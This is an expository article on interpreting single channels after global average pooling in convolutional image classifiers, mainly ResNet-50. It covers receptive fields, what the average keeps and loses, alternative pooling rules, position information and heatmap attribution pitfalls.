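# Interpreting single neurons after global average pooling in convolutional networks

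## How a convolutional network turns feature maps into single numbers

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly on images. A network that classifies images takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns one score for each class, such as "ostrich" or "ski resort". In many of these classifiers, the earlier layers produce a stack of small grids, and the second-to-last step replaces each grid with its mean. The class scores therefore depend on the image only through these means. Interpreting one of the means involves finding out what in an image makes it large and how it affects the scores.

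ResNet-50, a classifier with 50 layers of adjustable weights, is a convenient running example. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, along with shallower and deeper versions, and trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 1.28 million training images. The design is still in use. In *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), astronomers chose it over two other ResNets and an older network to find star clusters around the Andromeda galaxy.

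### From pixels to feature maps

ResNet-50 normally receives a colour image of 224×224 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. Its first layer is a convolutional layer, made up of channels that work in parallel. Each channel has its own small block of weights, called a filter. The layer places the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats this with the same weights until it has covered the image. The results form a grid of cells called the channel's feature map. Because the weights stay the same, a channel that responds to vertical edges does so anywhere in the image, and its feature map records where they are.

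After the sum comes a simple non-linear step, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. For channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, with $x_{i,j}$ for the patch of input and $w_k$ for the filter, the whole operation is

$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^{\top} x_{i,j},\, 0).$$

In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through the arithmetic with inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give a sum of 0.666, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 give about −3.02, which the ReLU changes to 0.

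Later layers filter the previous layer's feature maps in the same way, and each filter spans all the incoming channels. In ResNet-50, the maps shrink from 112×112 cells after the first layer to 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, while the number of channels grows from 64 to 2,048. The maps shrink because some layers move their filters two positions at a time instead of one, a setting called the stride. Five such halvings reduce the image's width and height from 224 to 7.

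The network is called "residual" because each block of layers computes some function $F(x)$ of its input $x$ and then adds the input back through a shortcut, giving $F(x) + x$. The ReLU comes after this addition, so a channel in the 2,048 final maps can be inactive (zero) in a cell but never negative. Each final channel also combines the output of several filters, because the last stage has three blocks, and the second and third each add to the output of the block before.

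A cell's receptive field is the part of the input image that can influence it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width in pixels from the filter width $k_l$ and the stride $s_l$ of each layer $l$:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i.$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by $k_l - 1$ steps, and a step covers more pixels the more earlier layers have shrunk the grid. In ResNet-50, the first filter is 7 wide and adds 6 pixels, and the 3×3 max pooling adds another 4. Of the sixteen later layers with filters 3 wide, three add 8 pixels each, four add 16 each, six add 32 each and the last three add 64 each. Filters of width 1 add nothing. Including the 1 at the front of the formula, the total is 483, which matches the figure Araujo and colleagues list.

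The image is 224 pixels wide, so the receptive field of each of the 49 cells in a final map covers the entire image. (The version of ResNet-50 in PyTorch, a widely used software library, has its strides in slightly different places. The same sum gives 427 pixels there, which still covers nearly the whole image.) The top-left cell can therefore respond to pixels far outside the top-left forty-ninth of the picture. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the cell much more than pixels at the edge, because they reach it by more routes through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence falls off roughly along a bell curve and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

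### The average and the class scores

Global average pooling, or GAP, replaces each feature map by the mean of its cells. If $A_k(i,j)$ is the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of a map with $H$ rows and $W$ columns, then

$$z_k = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{W} A_k(i,j).$$

In ResNet-50, $H$ and $W$ are both 7, so each map has 49 cells. A map with the value 2.45 in ten cells and zero in the other 39 has $z_k = 24.5/49 = 0.5$, wherever those ten cells are. Pooling reduces 100,352 numbers (7×7×2,048) to 2,048. A pooled unit is a channel after this step, with one number per image.

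One layer remains, the linear head. It computes a score for each class $c$ as a weighted sum of the pooled values plus a constant:

$$y_c = \sum_{k} w_{c,k}\, z_k + b_c.$$

The score $y_c$ is the logit of class $c$. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 pooled units, the head has 2,048,000 weights and 1,000 constants, about 8% of all the parameters in the network. Weights can be negative, so a pooled unit can lower a class's score even though its own value is never below zero. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Feature Visualization* (2017) treats a logit as the amount of evidence the network has found for a class, and a probability as how likely the class is given all the evidence. Some implementations leave out this step. For example, the forward pass in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* applies the average and the linear head, then returns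 the logits without converting them.

### Where the operation came from

Earlier classifiers usually put all the values from the last feature maps into one long list and fed it to fully connected layers, in which every output has a separate weight for every input. This requires many weights. VGG-19, a 2014 network that still used this design, passes 7×7×512 = 25,088 values to a layer of 4,096 units, which takes about 103 million weights, four times as many as in all of ResNet-50. Having so many weights also makes overfitting more likely, where a network fits peculiarities of its training images that do not carry over to new ones.

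*Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed replacing the final fully connected layers with an average. Its last convolutional stage produces one feature map for each category, and the mean of each map goes straight into the softmax, with no linear head in between. The average has no parameters, so that layer cannot overfit. It is equivalent to a fully connected layer with weights fixed at $1/HW$ for the cells of a category's own map and zero for all others. Lin and colleagues also expected averaging to make the network less sensitive to shifts of the object within the image. Averaging also forces each map to serve as a "confidence map" for its category, because the cells of the cat map can affect the output only by raising the score for "cat".

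Lin and colleagues tested the effect on overfitting with CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. With a fully connected layer at the end, their network misclassified 11.59% of the test images. Adding dropout, a standard method that switches off a random half of the inputs during training, lowered the error to 10.88%. Replacing the fully connected layer with global average pooling lowered it to 10.41%. In a conventional convolutional network, pooling also did better than the fully connected layer alone (16.46% error against 17.56%), but dropout did better still, at 15.99%. Lin and colleagues suggested that one ordinary filter followed by a ReLU may be too weak to produce a good map of a whole category (their own design replaces each filter with a small multi-layer network). These small differences on one small dataset support the claim that global average pooling reduces overfitting,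 but hardly the claim that it is the best way to do so.

The evidence that each map corresponds to its category is visual. In the test images that Lin and colleagues show, the highest values in the correct category's map lie roughly over the object, even though the training data contained category labels but no object locations.

### Channels without an assigned meaning

ResNet-50 also uses global average pooling, but its channels don't each correspond to a class. He and colleagues put a learned linear head after the pooling step, so the network can have 2,048 channels for 1,000 classes. In Lin and colleagues' network, the fourth feature map stands for the fourth category on the list of classes. A pooled unit in ResNet-50 is instead an intermediate feature. Any meaning it has emerged during training, so interpreting the unit requires people to discover that meaning afterwards.

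It is not obvious that single channels are the right units to study. Training optimizes the network's class probabilities, which many different sets of pooled values could produce. If we replace the pooled values $z$ with $Qz$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix, and the head's weights $W$ with $WQ^{-1}$, the logits stay the same, but each new value can be a blend of all the old channels. If the original channels were no more meaningful than these blends, there would be little point in studying them one by one.

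In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied a version of AlexNet, an older network without global average pooling, that they had trained to recognise scenes. They counted how many distinct visual concepts from a large labelled collection matched a single channel in the last convolutional layer. They then applied a random rotation to the layer's 256 channels, and the count fell by 80%, even though a rotation loses no information and later layers could undo it exactly. Training had aligned many nameable features with individual channels, although the task did not require it. This is a reason to expect that examining single channels will often be informative, but it does not guarantee that any particular channel will be, and the count covers only concepts in the labelled collection.

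Networks can sometimes give each final channel an assigned meaning without losing much accuracy. Qian, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?*, removed the linear head from several modern networks and trained them with one final channel per class, as in the 2013 arrangement. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, a DenseNet-type network reached 76.90% accuracy this way, against 77.61% with a learned head. A small ResNet trained on 64 of the classes did slightly better without the head (74.25% against 73.94%). Two compact networks for mobile devices lost noticeably more accuracy on the full ImageNet task, mostly because the networks became too small, according to Qian and colleagues. The method also does not work when there are more classes than channels. Most networks in use keep the learned head, so their channels have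 no assigned meanings.

A name given to a channel applies only to the set of weights it was found in. PyTorch distributes two trained versions of ResNet-50 with the same architecture, which correctly classify 76.1% and 80.9% of ImageNet's validation images. There is no reason to expect channel 812 in one version to resemble channel 812 in the other.

### What people mean by "a neuron"

Feucht and Bau point out that researchers disagree on what counts as a neuron in a convolutional network. In *Feature Visualization*, a neuron is one channel at one position, and ResNet-50 has 100,352 of these just before average pooling. Many other papers use the word for a whole channel, which Bau and colleagues call a "unit". A unit's response to an image at that layer is a 7×7 map, which pooling reduces to a single number.

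A cell, a channel and a pooled unit are easy to confuse because they share weights and usually an index. Suppose someone reports that neuron 812 responds to dogs. If the neuron is a cell, the claim is about dogs in one part of the image, the cell's receptive field. If it is a channel, the claim is that the map tends to be high where the dog is. If it is a pooled unit, the claim is that the map's mean tends to be higher in images with dogs than in images without them, which can be true even if the cells with high values are over the grass rather than the dog.

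Researchers use several kinds of method to try to work out what a unit responds to. Feature visualisation generates an image that raises a chosen unit's value, usually by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step. Attribution starts from an existing image and divides a value among the image regions or units that produced it. Automatic description assigns a unit a word or phrase by comparing its responses over many images with a set of concepts.

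Several early versions of these methods needed the whole feature map. Bau and colleagues enlarged each channel's map to the size of the image, kept the regions where it exceeded a high threshold, and measured how well these overlapped with regions that people had labelled "lamp" or "wheel". A pooled value has no regions, so it can't be labelled this way. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) presents a method that doesn't need regions. It records the mean of a channel's map for every image in a collection, then finds the concept whose match scores across those images vary most similarly to the means. The match scores come from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text fits an image. The method uses only one number per image from the channel, and for a channel in the last layer of ResNet-50, that is the same number the linear head receives.

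## What the average keeps and what it loses

A pooled value depends both on how much of the feature map is active and on how strongly. Suppose that $n$ of the map's $N$ cells are above zero, and that the mean of those active cells is $m$. The silent cells add nothing to the sum, so

$$z = \frac{n}{N} \times m.$$

Global average pooling keeps only the product of a response's extent (the fraction of cells that are active) and its intensity (the mean activation of those cells). In a 7×7 map, one cell at 9.8, seven cells at 1.4 and all 49 cells at 0.2 each add up to 9.8, so the linear head receives a pooled value of 0.2 from all three maps. If the channel responds to dog fur, the first map might come from a small dog with very distinct fur, the second from a larger, blurrier dog, and the third from a carpet that looks slightly furry all over.

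Real maps are rarely zero outside the object. If an object covers a share $p$ of the cells, with mean value $s$ there and $b$ elsewhere, then $z = ps + (1-p)b$. A dog that covers four cells at 3.0, against a background of 0.1 in the other 45, gives 16.5/49, or about 0.34, and more than a quarter of that comes from the background. A photograph with no dog but a texture that raises every cell to 0.35 gives a slightly higher value. More generally, *Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) divides the inputs to the average into signal, which is relevant to the task, and noise. The overall average equals the average of the signal only if there is no noise or the two groups have the same mean. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, describes the usual result as the dilution of a small object's strong responses by weak responses elsewhere in the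 grid.

### Ranking images by mean or by maximum

Researchers often study a channel by collecting the images on which it responds most, measuring the response by either the mean or the maximum of its map. The two measures can rank images differently. For example, one image might produce a map with one cell at 9.8 and the other 48 at zero, while another produces a map with all 49 cells at 0.3. The first image ranks higher by maximum (9.8 versus 0.3) but lower by mean (0.2 versus 0.3).

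Over a large collection, the mean will tend to favour textures, backgrounds and objects that fill the frame, while the maximum will tend to favour small, distinct instances. The maximum is the natural choice for claims about what a channel's cells respond to most strongly, but claims about a pooled unit should use the mean, because the linear head receives only the mean. Recording the share of active cells and their mean strength as well takes little extra work and shows whether a high pooled value came from many active cells or strong activation.

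### The same object on a larger grid

A network with global average pooling accepts images of different sizes, since the mean of any grid is a single number. ResNet-50 turns a 224-pixel image into a 7×7 grid and a 448-pixel image into a 14×14 grid. An object 64 pixels wide covers roughly four cells in both. If a neuron's value is 3.0 in those cells and zero elsewhere, the pooled value is 12/49, or 0.245, on the smaller grid and 12/196, or 0.061, on the larger one. An object of fixed pixel size therefore contributes a quarter as much to the average when the image's width and height double.

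This applies when the larger image shows more of the scene. Enlarging the same photograph to 448 pixels also enlarges the object, so it keeps its share of the grid. But each cell then responds to a smaller piece of the object, and its value may change in ways that are hard to predict.

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, measured how image size affects the pooled values. They ran a ResNet-50 trained on 224-pixel images on ImageNet's validation photographs at several sizes. At 224 pixels, 0.5% of the pooled values were exactly zero and 1.2% were above 2. At 64 pixels, where the final grid is only 2×2 instead of 7×7, the figures were 29.8% and 11.9%. Four cells are much more likely than 49 to all be zero, and one large value affects their mean much more. At 448 pixels, the pooled values were less spread out than at 224, and fewer were zero.

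Accuracy, by contrast, rose from 77.0% at 224 pixels to 78.4% at 288, then fell to 76.6% at 448. Touvron and colleagues attribute the rise to random cropping, which enlarges objects during training, so that at the same image size a test object appears only about 0.8 times as large on average. They also found that retraining the last few layers at the new size brought the distribution of pooled values back close to the original. Without such retraining, a rule like "the unit is active above 1.5" is safe only at the image size used to set it.

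### What ReLU does before the average

ResNet-50 applies ReLU before averaging, so negative values become zero before they can cancel positive ones. A strongly negative response to the sky can't offset a positive response to the dog below it. For two cells with values +2 and −2, applying ReLU first gives 2 and 0, with a mean of 1, while averaging first gives 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. In general, the mean of the ReLU outputs is never smaller than the ReLU of the mean. ReLU also turns both −0.1 and −8 into zero, so the pooled value doesn't preserve how far below zero a cell's value was.

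No cell is negative, so a pooled value of zero means that every cell is zero. Zero is the only pooled value that determines the whole map. Touvron and colleagues found that only 0.5% of pooled values were zero at the standard size, or about ten of the 2,048 units on an average image. The other units all have positive values, so a positive value alone is very weak evidence that a unit has detected anything. It has to be compared with the same unit's values on other images.

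Two later families of convolutional classifiers, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt, do not end this way. EfficientNet's last activation function is $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which falls to about −0.28 for moderately negative inputs. ConvNeXt has no activation function after its last residual addition, so its cells can be far below zero. It also rescales the pooled values relative to one another before the linear head, so the number the head receives from one unit depends partly on the other units. In both families, a pooled value of zero may come from cancellation, for example between one cell at 2.5 and ten cells at −0.25. The formula that splits the pooled value into extent and intensity works only if one treats the positive and negative cells separately.

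### What other pooling rules would measure

The mean is one of several ways to reduce a map to a number. The table applies four of them to the example maps. All cells not mentioned are zero.

| Feature map | Mean | Maximum | Mean of the 7 highest cells | LogAvgExp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cell at 9.8 | 0.2 | 9.8 | 1.4 | 5.91 |
| Seven cells at 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| All 49 cells at 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
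| All 49 cells at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The maximum is the strength of the best match anywhere in the image. It separates the first three maps but ignores extent, so one wheel and twenty equally distinct wheels give the same number. A single outlier cell can also determine it. Averaging only the highest few cells is a compromise, but averaging the highest seven gives the same value for the first and second maps.

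LogAvgExp takes the exponential of each cell, averages the results, and takes the logarithm:

$$\mathrm{LAE} = t \,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} \exp\frac{A(i,j)}{t}\right).$$

The constant $t$, called the temperature, is 1 in the table. The result approaches the maximum as $t$ approaches zero, and the mean as $t$ grows. Lowe, Trappenberg and Oore (2021), in *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator*, derive the rule from the idea that pooling should work like the word "or", because an image contains a cat if there is a cat anywhere in it. If each cell holds an unnormalised log-probability that the feature is present there, "or" corresponds to adding the exponentials and taking the logarithm. The sum grows with the number of cells $N$, so they divide it by $N$ to keep grids of different sizes comparable.

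Under this rule the scalar would mean something like "the feature is present somewhere". But the argument requires cells that can be negative. After a ReLU, every inactive cell is zero, and a log-odds of zero means even odds, not absence. The last column of the table is therefore only an arithmetic comparison. In their CIFAR tests, Lowe and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a version that scales negative values by a learned factor instead of removing them. Over 30 training runs, an 18-layer network with average pooling misclassified 5.26% of CIFAR-10 images and 22.16% of CIFAR-100 images. With LogAvgExp and one learned temperature, the errors were 4.98% and 21.55%. With a separate temperature for each channel, the CIFAR-100 error was 22.54%, slightly worse than with the plain average. The "or" reading may be the better theory of what pooling is for, but it improved accuracy little in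 these tests.

A network can also learn how much each position should count. Rahimzadeh, Safi and colleagues (2021), in *Wise-SrNet*, gave every channel its own grid of non-negative weights in place of the fixed 1/49. They first averaged small neighbourhoods of cells, because a full set of weights led to overfitting. They report accuracy gains of 2 to 8 percentage points on 224-pixel images, and 3 to 26 points on 512-pixel images of indoor scenes, where the plain average compresses 256 cells into one number. A unit in such a network would measure a feature in the places where it was useful during training, which is harder to describe than an average.

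#### Attention pooling in CLIP

Some versions of CLIP, the model that scores how well a text fits an image, process the image with a modified ResNet. These versions are an important exception for anyone interpreting pooled units, because they have no global average pooling at the end. *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP* (2021) describes how the final layer instead uses the average of all the cells as a query and compares it with the features at each location to determine how much that location should count.

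Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write the operation out. The layer treats each position in the final grid as a vector with one entry per channel, and adds the mean vector to the list as an extra item. It then adds a learned vector to each item that depends only on its position. Several attention heads (parallel parts of the layer, not to be confused with the linear head) each assign weights $a_{i,h}$ to the items, and each head's weights add up to one. If $x_{i,k}$ is the entry for channel $k$ in item $i$, the channel's scalar in head $h$ is

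$$u_{k,h} = \sum_{i=0}^{N} a_{i,h}\, x_{i,k}.$$

Each head then multiplies its scalar by a fixed vector for that channel, and the layer adds up the results over all channels and heads.

Each $u_{k,h}$ is still a weighted average, but the weights change from image to image and depend on all the channels. Suppose a channel's map has two cells with values 4 and 0, leaving aside the extra item and the position vectors. The plain mean is 2. A head that puts 90% of its weight on the first cell gives a scalar of 3.6, and one that puts 20% there gives 0.8. If another object in the image shifts the weights, both scalars change even though the channel's map stays the same.

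Bu and Gandelsman measured how much accuracy is lost by summarising each channel with one number. Their CLIP model classified 70.7% of ImageNet validation images correctly. When they replaced each channel's total contribution with its best one-dimensional approximation, accuracy fell to 66.9%. With four dimensions per channel, it was 70.0%. Using one dimension for each pair of channel and attention head lost nothing, as the formula implies. A pair can also be more specific than its channel. For example, channel 624 contributes most on images of butterflies in general, but its contribution through attention head 21 is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. The mean of a CLIP-ResNet channel is still a legitimate summary of its map, but the rest of the model doesn't receive that mean.

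The pooling rule also affects what the channels learn. Under the mean, raising any cell by 1 raises the pooled value by 1/49, so training rewards a response equally wherever it occurs. Under the maximum, only the highest cell affects the pooled value. Measuring a channel's maximum in a mean-pooled network is useful, but a network trained with maximum pooling would probably have learned different channels. Karjauv similarly argues against treating pooling rules as interchangeable.

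### Whether location is lost

Shuffling the 49 cells of a map leaves their mean unchanged. Lin and colleagues write that averaging "sums out the spatial information". The usual textbook view is that a network with global pooling responds to what is in an image, not where it is. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) illustrates this with 16×16 images of either a plus sign or a circle. A small convolutional network with global max pooling, trained on shapes near the centre, classifies shapes near the corners with no loss of accuracy.

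Shuffling the cells of a finished map leaves the average unchanged, but moving an object in the picture can change the cells' values and therefore their average. One reason is the stride. Neighbouring cells in ResNet-50's final map are 32 pixels apart in the picture, so moving a dog by five pixels doesn't move its responses by a whole number of cells. The other main reason is padding. A filter centred on the edge of a grid needs inputs from beyond the edge, and networks usually fill these in with zeros.

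A one-dimensional example shows how padding can reveal location. A filter of width 3 is applied to a row of five pixels, and its only non-zero weight is a 1 on the right-hand neighbour, so each output cell copies the pixel to its right. If the only bright pixel (value 1) is the last one, the fourth output cell is 1 and the pooled value is 0.2. If the bright pixel is the first one, its copy would belong one place to the left of the row, where there is no cell, so every output cell is 0 and so is the pooled value. The average ignores the order of the cells in both cases, but the pooled value still depends on whether the bright pixel is at the left edge.

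Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, found that training produces filters of this kind. They placed the same patch at the top left or bottom right of an image and trained a network to classify its position. The network had one convolutional layer with a single 5×5 filter, zero padding, a ReLU and global max pooling, and it reached perfect accuracy. In a deep network the effect reaches well beyond the edge, since each layer passes border information further inwards. Kayhan and van Gemert tested this by surrounding the two possible positions with a black border of increasing width. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the positions with a 128-pixel border, whereas every pixel in a standard 224-pixel image is within 112 pixels of an edge.

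### Pooled units that report location

In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) concluded that information about position survives the average because it is encoded in which channels are active. They placed a small CIFAR-10 photograph in one square of an otherwise black 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 grid and trained networks based on ResNet-18 to identify the square. Like the original 2013 network, their first design, GAPNet, has no linear head and has one final channel per answer, in this case one per square. When the photograph is in the ninth square, the ninth pooled unit must therefore have the highest value for the network to answer correctly, wherever in that unit's map the activity lies.

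The second design, PermuteNet, keeps the linear head but randomly shuffles the pooled values before they reach it, so the head receives all the numbers but no information about which channel each one came from. Islam and colleagues also trained both designs to name the object in the photograph instead of its square. With zero padding, the accuracies were as follows.

| Task and network | 3×3 grid | 5×5 grid | 7×7 grid |
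|---|---|---|---|
| Location, GAPNet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Location, PermuteNet | 78.8% | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Location, guessing | 11.1% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Object, GAPNet | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Object, PermuteNet | 73.6% | 72.2% | 69.9% |

The first row shows that a pooled unit can mean "there is something in the top right corner", and that a set of such units can give the location without error. This doesn't depend on zeros at the border, since GAPNet also reached 100% on all three grids when Islam and colleagues filled the border with mirrored or repeated image content.

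They also conclude from the shuffled networks that position depends on the order of the channels while the identity of the object mostly doesn't, but the evidence for this is weaker. Once the shuffle has removed the channels' identities, a linear head can rely on little except the total of the pooled values. The network then has to arrange all its possible answers along something close to a single scale, which gets harder as the number of answers grows. The location task has 9, 25 or 49 answers, whereas the object task always has 10. On the 3×3 grid, where the numbers are similar, PermuteNet does about equally well on both tasks (78.8% and 73.6%). Even there, shuffling lowered accuracy more on location, by 21 points against 9, so some of the contrast may be real. But much of the collapse in location accuracy on larger grids could come from the number of answers.

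### Location in networks trained for other tasks

GAPNet learned to report location because its training rewarded that. In their supplement, Islam and colleagues tested whether the pooled units of an ordinary classifier also carry location information. They froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, showed it the same photographs on black grids, and trained only a small readout to identify which square each photograph was in. The readout computes a weighted sum of the channels in each cell of the feature map, then averages over the cells. Since both steps are linear, this is the same as taking a weighted sum of the pooled values, so the experiment tests what a linear head could extract from them. The readout recovered the location, but failed when they shuffled the channels. A network trained for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, gave the same result.

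An ordinary classifier's pooled values therefore contain information about location. The readout can combine slight differences across all 512 pooled units of a ResNet-18, so any one unit need not be a location detector. The result also doesn't show that the classifier's own head uses the information. A photograph on a black canvas is an unusual input, and its location signals may be much clearer than those in a normal scene.

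Earlier and later work supports the finding that position information is common in trained networks. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, had already found a surprising amount of it in commonly used models, before any pooling. *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (2022) introduces a measure of the pattern that padding leaves in feature maps and reports that the pattern is significantly stronger after training than before, so training evidently adds to whatever the architecture supplies.

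#### Searching for position-specific channels

Islam and colleagues looked for channels that depend on position by mirroring each image left to right and recording how much each pooled value changed. Mirroring keeps the objects the same and changes only their positions, so a channel with a large average change should be sensitive to position. They applied this to a segmentation network built on ResNet-50 and trained on street scenes, then set the channels that changed most, out of 2,048, to zero. The network's score (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes) was initially 74.0%. Removing the top 100 channels lowered it to 71.9%, compared with 73.4% for 100 random channels. Removing the top 500 lowered it to 64.7%, compared with 70.5% for 500 random channels.

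They also looked for channels tied to one side of the image, by keeping the sign of the change and using scenes with pedestrians on only one side. Removing the ten highest-ranked "left" channels lowered the score on the left half of the image by 0.6 points, while removing ten "right" channels lowered that score by 0.08.

The mirror test changes orientation as well as position, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge, so a channel that responds to cars facing left will react to it even if the cars' location doesn't matter to its response. They repeated the ranking with mirrored filters and saw a similar pattern of damage. The ranking also uses the raw size of the change, so channels with generally large values will tend to rank high, and removing them might hurt performance more than removing random channels, whether or not they encode position. This objection applies less to the side-specific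 result, because the damage depended on the side, but that effect is small. Segmentation also requires a network to track location, so finding these channels in a segmentation network is weak evidence of how many a classifier has.

#### Border detectors in ordinary classifiers

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, searched standard ImageNet classifiers for filters that detect the image border. They compared each filter's outputs along the four edges with its outputs in the centre, and counted it as a border detector if the edge values were distinct even from the most extreme central ones. In ResNet-50 they found 81, or 2.0% of the filters they examined. A slightly looser cut-off gives 193. These are 3×3 filters inside the network. The pooled units come after a further layer of 1×1 filters and can get border information only from the 3×3 filters.

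To see whether the classifier uses these filters, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues changed their padding from zeros to mirrored content, which hides the border, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The average probability of some classes changed by up to about 10%, with "drum" falling by 9% and "cheetah" rising by 10%. The same change to 81 other filters had very little effect on most classes. The classifier therefore uses the border signal, but the signal seldom changes the predicted label. Among the 5,000 validation images whose logits changed most, only 67 received a different label.

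Padding can also make a channel's response to an object depend on where the object is. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2021) showed that padding systematically raises or weakens activity at certain locations, enough to interfere with the detection of small objects. The same small object can therefore add more to a pooled value in one part of the image than in another. Two training methods reduce these effects. *Random Padding Data Augmentation* (2023) varies the padding at random during training, so the network can extract less position information. *Improving Translation Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks with Peripheral Prediction Padding* (Mukai and Yamanaka, 2023) has the network learn suitable padding values instead of using zeros, which made a segmentation network less sensitive to shifts.

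#### Vertical arrangement

A channel can also respond to how things are arranged relative to one another. Averaging can't erase this because the arrangement has already affected the cells' values. In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found signs of this in the last convolutional layer of several ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50. Each filter's weights formed horizontal stripes when plotted by position. Such a filter treats the left and right of its input alike but weights the top, middle and bottom differently, so it might respond to one texture above another.

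Training on images turned by 90 degrees made the stripes vertical, so they come from the photographs, not the software. Petrov and colleagues then trained networks without global pooling. The stripes disappeared in ResNet-50 and InceptionV1 but not in VGG19. They hypothesize that striped filters preserve some spatial information that pooling would otherwise remove. If that is right, a pooled unit in ResNet-50 may have a high value for sky above grass and a low one for grass above sky, even when the amounts of sky and grass are the same.

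## Finding the image regions behind a unit's value

Attribution for a pooled unit is easy on the final 7×7 grid, because the value is already a sum over the cells:

$$z_k = \sum_{i,j} \frac{A_k(i,j)}{HW}.$$

Each cell contributes its own value divided by 49, and these contributions add up to $z_k$. In the earlier example, a dog covers four cells at 3.0, and the other 45 cells are at 0.1. The dog's cells contribute 12/49, or 0.245, and the background contributes 4.5/49, or 0.092. The unit map, which is the feature map laid over the image, therefore accounts for all of the pooled value, cell by cell.

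Many attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. The gradient of $z_k$ with respect to any cell in its feature map is $1/(HW)$. On a 7×7 map, this is 1/49 for every cell in every image, whether the cell covers a dog or grass, so the gradient alone contains no information about location at this layer. Multiplying it by the cell's value gives the cell's share of $z_k$. Gradients differ between positions only when taken with respect to earlier layers, because filters and ReLUs lie between those layers and the average.

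### From the grid to a heatmap

People rarely look at the 49 numbers themselves. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), a study of which image features classifiers rely on, rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image, converts it to colours from blue (low) to red (high), and adds the colours to the photograph. Each of these steps can mislead the viewer.

Rescaling hides how strongly the unit responded. A map that peaks at 0.05 and a map of the same shape that peaks at 5.0 give identical heatmaps, although one pooled value is a hundred times the other. Since nearly every unit in ResNet-50 has a positive value on nearly every image, almost any unit will produce a convincing red area on almost any photograph. It helps to print the pooled value beside the heatmap, or to use one colour scale for all of a unit's images, set for example by a high percentile of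 its cell values over a large collection.

If the rescaling subtracts the map's minimum, it also hides any uniform background. In the dog example, the 45 background cells turn the same blue as inactive cells, although they contributed 27% of the pooled value. In a more extreme case, a carpet that produces activations of 1.0 in 48 cells and 1.1 in the last one appears as a single red spot on blue, but that spot contributes only about 2% of the pooled value. Dividing by the maximum without subtracting keeps the background visible but still loses the map's overall strength.

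Enlarging the map turns 49 numbers into 50,176 pixels but adds no detail finer than the 32-pixel spacing between cells. Interpolation between the cells produces smooth contours, which can seem to follow the outline of an animal.

The enlarged map may also be slightly out of place. Ordinary resizing puts a cell's value at the middle of its 32-pixel square, so column $u$, counting from zero, lands at pixel $32u + 15.5$. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* gives a formula for where the centre of a cell's receptive field actually lies:

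$$c = uS - P + \frac{r-1}{2}.$$

Here $S$ is the combined stride of all the layers, $P$ is their combined padding and $r$ is the width of the receptive field. For the ResNet-50 listed there, these are 32, 239 and 483, which puts the centre at pixel $32u + 2$. By this calculation, the heatmap is about 13 pixels too far to the right and 13 pixels too low. Trained filters can be lopsided, and much of the receptive field of a border cell lies outside the image, so this offset is better treated as a possible error of nearly half a cell than as a correction to apply everywhere.

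A smaller problem is that the map's colours mix with the photograph's when overlaid on it, so the same activation looks different over snow than over a black coat.

### Why a cell is not a patch of pixels

A red square in a heatmap may not mark the pixels that caused the response, because the receptive field of every final cell in ResNet-50 covers the whole image. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) raises this objection to a family of classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples. These classifiers explain a decision by enlarging a late map and drawing a box around its highest 5% of values. In most of the architectures that earlier work had used, each cell depended on every pixel of the input, so the cause of the response may lie outside the box.

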